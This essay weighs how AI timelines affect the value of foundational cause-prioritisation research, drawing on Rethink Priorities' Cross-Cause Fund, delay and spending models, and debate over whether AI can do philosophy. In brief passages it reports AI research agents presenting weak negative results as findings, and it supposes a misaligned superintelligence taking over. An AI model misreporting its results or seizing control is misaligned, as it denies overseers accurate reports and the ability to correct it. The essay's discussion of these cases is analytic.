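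*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* made this complaint around 2020. The writer was a former organiser of effective altruism in London who had moved into policy work around the UK Parliament, and had assumed that FHI or GPI was making progress on how to compare causes. While considering a career change, the writer looked for the results and found a "massive gaping hole".

The essay scores each of five kinds of research out of ten. Basic comparison of a wide range of causes gets 5, and practical research on how to influence the long term gets 6. Work on what people with different ethical views should prioritise gets 0. Research for people who have political power or media influence to use, rather than money, gets 2, and evidence on development that goes beyond randomised trials gets 1. The total is 14 out of 50, or 28 per cent. The scores are one person's impressions from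 published plans and agendas, and the writer did not claim to have interviewed the organisations.

When the essay appeared, both Oxford institutes were open and Open Philanthropy's AI budget was a small fraction of what it is now. The turn to AI therefore did not create the shortage. The writer was dissatisfied even with GPI, which had so far produced only philosophy papers, and hoped for answers before philosophers were likely to agree on any. On that view, GPI's closure ended some useful work but did not cause the main gap.

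The essay's explanations still apply. A new research group with no money to grant and no large audience struggles to show donors how its conclusions will change anything. Few people know enough ethics, economics and history to compare very different projects. Organisations that begin by comparing causes often reach a conclusion and then specialise, which leaves donors thinking that someone is still comparing causes. The essay gave FHI's growing attention to AI and 80,000 Hours' priority paths as examples. LawAI later specialised in the same way, and 80,000 Hours specialised further in 2025.

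Davis makes a similar complaint in *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* (2026). GiveWell compares health charities and Animal Charity Evaluators compares animal charities, he writes, but no similar group compares the two fields with each other or with AI risk. People make those much larger choices by intuition or a rough split between causes. Davis has an interest in saying so, since his organisation sells and raises money for the alternative, but the 2020 essay reached much the same conclusion, and its writer did not want the job.

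In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund, which collects donations and divides them among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' researchers estimate how much good each fund does with extra money, and how quickly that falls as the fund grows. They divide the effects into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and calculate them under eight attitudes to risk. They then apply 14 worldviews, each a set of beliefs on questions such as how much animals and the distant future matter, and assign each worldview a probability.

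Within one worldview, a fund's score is the sum of its effects in each period multiplied by the weight on that period:

S = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w₆I₆

Here I is the effect in a period and w is that period's weight. Suppose a health fund does 10 units of good in the first period and none later, while a catastrophe fund does 1 unit in the first period and a million in the last. If the first period has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 0, the health fund scores 10 and the catastrophe fund scores 1. If the last period's weight rises to 0.0001, the catastrophe fund scores 101 and the health fund still scores 10. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this sensitivity and uses several worldviews, including some that ignore the far future, partly so that a tiny weight in one of them does not decide the whole result.

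Three foundational questions that GPI studied now affect how the fund divides its money: how much weight to give the far future, how to value an animal's welfare and how to treat moral uncertainty. A commenter found that the simple version of the accompanying tool let users either give animals no weight or give a shrimp at least a thousandth of a person's capacity for welfare. He thought many reasonable estimates were above zero but far below a thousandth. Davis replied that an advanced setting allows other values, and that the simple version left out detail to stay usable.

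Rethink Priorities wants to compare individual interventions, but it does not yet have the staff to assess many of them, so it compares funds instead. Each fund still chooses projects within its own field. US charity law excludes political giving, which could matter a great deal for AI policy.

Rethink Priorities takes no fee from the fund, so a donor can now have money divided across causes for free. Someone else has to pay for the research used to decide the division, and by Davis's account few funders do. In late 2025 Rethink Priorities was seeking $825,000 to expand its cross-cause research, as much as the whole Worldview Investigations team spent that year.

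## Arguments about the value of foundational research when AI is near

A donor could agree with Rethink Priorities that too few people compare causes but still decline to give the $825,000 because they expect AI to arrive before the research is useful. MIRI's leaders gave roughly that reason for dropping agent foundations. Short AI timelines do make slow research a worse bet, but perhaps by less than one would expect, and a lot depends on whether the research is still useful after AI arrives.

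### The cost of being late

Suppose transformative AI arrives at a constant yearly rate r, so that its chance of arriving in the next month doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. Research that takes L years to matter then has probability e^(−rL) of mattering before AI arrives. AI has an even chance of arriving within about 14 years if r = 0.05, and within about three and a half years if r = 0.2.

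A report for a regulator might take two years to matter, while a line of philosophy that first has to win over other academics might take ten. If AI makes both worthless when it arrives, the philosophy needs eight more years without AI. To match the report's expected value, it must be worth e^(8r) times as much if it succeeds, where r is the annual rate at which AI is expected to arrive. That is 1.5 times as much at the lower rate and 5 times at the higher one.

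Research may also keep a fraction k of its value after AI arrives. Its expected value is then proportional to e^(−rL) + k(1 − e^(−rL)), so taking longer reduces that value less.

| Yearly rate r | Chance that two-year research is in time | Chance that ten-year research is in time | Times as valuable the slow project must be if k = 0 | If k = 0.1 | If k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
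| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Foundational research is supposed to offer gains much larger than the factor of five that would rule out the slower of two similar reports. A new view of population ethics could change the value a funder puts on preventing extinction many times over, or even make it negative. Someone who expects AI very soon can therefore still favour slow research if they are fairly confident that it would succeed and that somebody would act on it.

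Disagreement about k can matter as much as disagreement about timelines. With r at 0.2 and k at one half, the slow project needs to be 1.5 times as valuable. The same is true for a donor who expects AI much later but thinks it will make the research worthless. k should be close to zero if AI seizes control, or if it can answer the same question within days. It should be higher if people still make the important decisions and need to have understood the issues beforehand.

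Nick Bostrom discounts some research for a different reason. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of his 2014 book, explains that he treats a discovery as making information available earlier. If AI would have supplied the answer anyway, the discoverer has added only the years in between. If AI arrives at a constant rate r, the expected wait for it after a project finishes is 1/r, so the project provides e^(−rL)/r expected years of use. When r rises from 0.05 to 0.2, this falls from 18 years to 3.4 for the quick project and from 12 years to 0.7 for the slow one. Short timelines therefore reduce the value of even quick research if its benefits build up year by year. They have less effect on the value of research that informs a single decision, such as what values to give the first very powerful AI system, because that research only has to be ready when the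 decision is made.

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should affect the whole portfolio of work. In July 2026 he told 80,000 Hours interviewer Rob Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that AI arrives within ten years, which is roughly consistent with 80,000 Hours' revised forecast. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, the donor should choose a ten-year project over a two-year one only if it would be at least about 1.7 times as valuable.

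Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for slow research. A donor who gives equal odds to r = 0.05 and r = 0.2 should average the chances of finishing in time under each rate, which makes the required factor 2.1. Using the average rate, 0.125, would give 2.7, because it understates the chance that AI takes a long time, which is when slow research is useful. But assuming a constant rate overstates the case for slow research if AI progress is speeding up.

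### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written while he was at FHI, Toby Ord argues that people are nearsighted about time. Someone who spends a decade on a distant risk may find that they chose the wrong risk or approach, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

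Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Ord's examples are setting the course, improving skills or organisations, and growth, such as recruiting future researchers. He thought an hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours of work, and that early effort of these kinds might be worth ten times as much as late effort. He also considered serial depth, meaning that some research has stages that people must complete in order, so adding staff at the end can't make up for a late start. This could be a reason to begin foundational work early, but he was least sure about this factor, and the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

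When Ord wrote in 2014, experts surveyed by FHI gave a median date of 2040 for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading AI researchers among them gave 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended more course setting and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. FHI closed ten years later, and spending on technical AI safety rose sharply soon afterwards. There is no evidence in the record that anyone was following Ord's schedule, but the reasoning that supported broad strategic work in 2014 now supports much of the move to AI safety, because the problem is clearer and less time is left to benefit from a better course.

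Ord later added a reason for doing direct work early, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on its risks, so each will have made more difference. Suppose returns are logarithmic and researchers will have put in 1,000 years of work if AI comes early but 10,000 if it comes late. One more year of work is worth ten times as much in the early case. A donor who thinks AI will probably come late may therefore be right to fund work that assumes it will come early. This argument favours direct work on AI over foundational research, which usually takes too long to help in the early case.

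### Spending now or later

A donor can also invest the money and give it away later. At a real return of 5 per cent, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century. Philip Trammell, an economist at GPI, developed the theory of when such patience makes sense. His paper *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) considers funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, the patient funder spends nothing at first, because the impatient one is already paying, and later does all the spending. A patient funder with a small share of the money might do best to invest for centuries.

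AI complicates this plan because it could make the savings useless. If that happens at a rate of r = 0.05 a year, a 5 per cent return only just compensates for the risk. At r = 0.2, the same return leaves the fund losing about 14 per cent of its expected value each year. The notes to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* mention two ways saved money could lose its use. Humanity might destroy itself first, or future people might be so rich that philanthropy could do little for them. AI could bring about either. The case for saving therefore depends heavily on whether money is still useful after AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that it is, and models donors' gain as the logarithm of their remaining capital.

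A patient donor could save for foundational research while others spend on AI, and pay for the philosophy afterwards, but saving money doesn't keep a research team together. A donor who wants an institute like GPI in 2035 will first have to train and recruit people. Keeping a small team employed now would preserve some of the expertise needed later.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examines the same choice for AI funders. It models a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and the rest earns interest. Both kinds of spending improve preparedness. As preparedness increases, the probability of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

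In most cases the best plan was to spend between 5 and 35 per cent of the capital a year, while the actual rate was at most 3 per cent. If safety was hard, the best rate was 35 per cent if AGI was likely by about 2030 and 5 per cent if it was likely only by about 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated the capital at $4 billion, so the range was $200 million to $1.4 billion a year. The amount Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026 falls within that range.

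This is a good argument for spending faster on AI, but not for spending less on philosophy. Both of the funder's options in the model are ways to make AI go well, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the model doesn't cover how donors should weigh that goal against others. They find that a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely bet on it coming late. The main exceptions are cases where success is unlikely in the near term but a few decades of preparation would make it much more likely. Someone who thinks alignment requires a deep new theory might believe that AI is such a case.

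They guess that research goes out of date more slowly than lobbying. They assume that research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year and influence about 25 per cent, so after ten years research would keep 74 per cent of its value and influence 8 per cent. Research tied to a particular technology could lose value much faster. They guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. A sound result in population ethics should last longer than influence or research on a particular technology. These numbers are very rough, and Cook says that some of them took only about five minutes to estimate.

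### When a budget reveals a belief

A simple model shows when outsiders can infer a funder's beliefs from how it divides its money. Suppose spending x on foundational research does a·ln(x) units of good and spending y on AI does b·ln(y), so each doubling of spending in a field adds the same amount of good. The last pound does a/x units of good in foundational research and b/y in AI. The funder does the most good when these are equal, so x/y = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 9, a budget of 100 splits into 10 for foundational research and 90 for AI, and a budget of 600 splits into 60 and 540.

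If returns worked this way, a growing budget could not explain a falling share for foundational research. The funder would have to have changed its mind about the weights. With other curves, the share can fall without any change of belief. Cook and Corlouer raise research spending to the power 0.3 and influence spending to the power 0.2. If foundational research had the lower exponent and AI work the higher one, a sixfold rise in AI spending would lower the best ratio of foundational to AI spending by about a fifth.

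Limits on hiring distort the ratio much more. Suppose the funder with weights of 1 and 9 and a budget of 600 wants to spend 60 on foundational research, but can find only enough good researchers to spend 20. It puts the other 580 into AI. An outsider who sees this split will conclude that the funder gives AI 29 times the weight of foundational research, when the true figure is nine. The next pound in foundational research would do about three times as much good as the next pound in AI if there were someone to hire with it. FHI's hiring freeze was a limit of this kind, unrelated to what the funder believed.

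Other donors can also distort the ratio. If they already give 70 to foundational research, the combined total is 670, and the same funder would want 67 of that to go to the field. Because the field already has more than 67, the funder gives nothing, although it values the field as much as before. If those donors leave and the funder still gives nothing, that is better evidence that it has a low opinion of the field.

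Cook and Corlouer noted in 2022 that funders seemed short of capacity to vet proposals and of good projects that could grow. Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers distorts the ratio in the same way. Unspent money is one sign of such a limit, because a funder that was free to spend in both fields would have spent it in one of them.

### Whether philosophy can wait for AI

If AI will soon do philosophy better than people can, a donor might fund alignment now and leave philosophy for later. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument, then criticize it, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). According to the argument, if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take over and other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve them, so only alignment needs work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for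 some subjects, such as drug discovery, where a long manual search has little point if AI will soon search far faster.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, is hopeful about AI philosophers and gives odds of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Progress could be quick because philosophy needs no laboratory. Evolution didn't select people for true beliefs about ethics or time, yet they seem to have acquired some, perhaps as a by-product of general intelligence, and AI might do the same. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models somewhere between most undergraduates and doctoral students at philosophy.

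These odds leave a 40 per cent chance that AI cannot settle the questions, in which case human work on them might keep its value. Setting k at 0.4 in the delay model lowers the factor that slow research must overcome at r = 0.2 from 5 to 1.7. That value of k is probably too favourable to human philosophers, since Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI to get closer to the truth than people do, even if it never reaches it.

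The main difficulty is that nobody can check most philosophical answers. Mathematics shows how much checking helps. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in November 2026 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

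AI did much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one question to each agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credits for computing. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

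The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the authors' own, but they lacked judgement. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

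The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol and planned to repeat the test with newer models, which may not fail in the same ways.

Most philosophy looks more like those two studies than like the Riemann hypothesis. Computers can check part of it. Population ethics, for example, includes theorems showing that certain attractive principles can't all be true, and a machine could verify such proofs and may soon find many more. But somebody still has to decide which principle to give up, which no proof checker can do, and to notice which theorems would be worth having. A person posed the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians had agreed for over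 a century that it was important. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and produced finished papers on them. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at forming questions that matter.

AI is already useful to philosophers for smaller tasks. The notes to Wiblin's February 2026 interview with MacAskill mention "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". If AI becomes very good at answering clear questions before it becomes good at choosing which questions to ask, philosophers who can do the choosing will get more done. That would be a reason to employ some foundational researchers during the transition, though perhaps fewer than GPI had.

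Bentham's Bulldog suggests ways round the checking problem. People can often recognize better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers could train AI systems slightly better than themselves, which would then judge the next generation, and so on. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough. Errors could build up. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 35 per cent.

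Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build AI systems that reason in different ways, test them on questions with checkable answers, and ask the best performers about philosophy. The plan is sensible, but a system could be excellent at physics and forecasting and still start from bad moral intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog would look for agreement between systems produced by several methods. That helps only if the systems' mistakes are independent, and systems trained on much the same human writing may make the same ones.

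Even donors who want AI to do the philosophy have a reason to fund some philosophers first, because somebody has to study the methods for doing this before anyone relies on them. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. Moorhouse interviewed Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about how philosophy makes progress. Forethought's summary of the interview lists the question of whether AI's wisdom will lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people may have to make large decisions with powerful tools but poor advice.

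### Decisions that come before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse object to waiting mainly because some decisions will come before AI can help with them. Companies already have to specify how their models should behave. Suppose a model must obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide how likely a violation must be before the model refuses. A later, wiser AI could suggest a better rule, but by then people may have used the earlier model to seize power.

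Other opportunities may close early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Countries are also setting norms for autonomous weapons now. New institutions take years to negotiate, and officials who first encounter an idea during a crisis may not have time to absorb it.

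Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of controlling everything after superintelligence, and each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. A guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each country, and an even chance of the whole is worth 0.5, so both should agree to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. If people want a fair agreement, they need to work out what it would look like before then.

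Little of this supports the more timeless parts of GPI's agenda. Governments can negotiate a space treaty without settling how to compare infinite worlds. The moral status of digital minds is more urgent because companies may create such minds, and set precedents for treating them, before anyone has a good theory. Population ethics falls somewhere between, because a funder dividing next year's budget between preventing extinction and helping people alive today needs some working view of it, but may not need the best possible one.

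Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 29*, he wanted people to work on time-sensitive problems before timeless ones, but he counted strategic analysis as urgent. In particular, he wanted people to search for crucial considerations, ideas that could show that an apparently good project is harmful. By that standard, much of FHI's macrostrategy work should have continued, while many questions in pure philosophy could wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see some value in preparing questions and data for AI, since getting its help even a few months earlier could matter when events are moving fast.

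### The value of the next project

The shift of money to AI may have made the next foundational project more valuable. If returns are logarithmic, the value of adding a researcher is inversely proportional to the number already at work. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPI's closure reduced the number of staff ranking whole causes from about 20 to four, so the next researcher would be five times as valuable as before. That increase would roughly cancel the penalty for ten-year research at r = 0.2.

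This assumes that a small field works like a large one, which may be wrong because researchers need colleagues to find their mistakes, supervisors to train them and somebody to organise workshops. If progress follows an S-shaped curve like the one Cook and Corlouer use for success with AI, a field that has shrunk to four people could be on the flat part at the bottom, where adding one more researcher makes hardly any difference. A donor might then have to fund a whole group to have much effect.

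Mistakes about priorities also cost more as budgets grow. Suppose a $5 million research programme improves how a funder divides one year's grants. If the budget is $168 million, as Coefficient Giving's AI commitments were in 2024, the programme pays for itself by making the grants 3 per cent more effective. If the budget is $1 billion, half a per cent is enough. But at r = 0.2, ten-year research has only a 0.14 chance of being in time, so with the $1 billion budget it would have to make the grants 3.7 per cent more effective. Two-year research would need about 0.75 per cent. Bigger AI budgets therefore strengthen the case for quick work on priorities much more clearly than the case for a new GPI.

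Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests how large such a mistake could be. It criticizes Bostrom's principle that people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. That sole focus would make sense if nearly all likely futures fell into two groups, one much better than the other. If many futures fall between those groups in value, the argument of *Better Futures* applies, and ignoring it could lead to harmful decisions. A funder who accepted the argument might divide a billion dollars quite differently.

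The obvious reply to the argument from neglect is that people working on AI now do this thinking themselves. Forethought's publication of such a paper supports that reply. Forethought's *Our research* also covers the moral claims of digital beings and the race for resources in space, along with AI-enabled autocracy. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, writes about how AI should do philosophy. Ord has become a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which received a large grant shortly before GPI closed, and he still writes about how to plan under uncertainty. On this view, some of the foundational research that seemed to have ended has continued at other organizations.

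Another point in the reply's favour is that researchers who work near decision-makers know which questions are about to matter and don't have to persuade a whole academic discipline first. If that shortens the lag from ten years to two, the chance that their work arrives in time rises from 0.14 to 0.67 at the higher rate, a bigger gain than most improvements in the quality of the research could bring.

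But Rethink Priorities' objection to comparing only kinds of AI work applies here too. These researchers may well discover that a neglected subject such as space law matters because of AI, but one who concluded that the money should go to something other than AI would be arguing against their employer's purpose. The claim that cause prioritisation continues within AI work would be more credible if one of these groups advised a large funder to spend less on AI.
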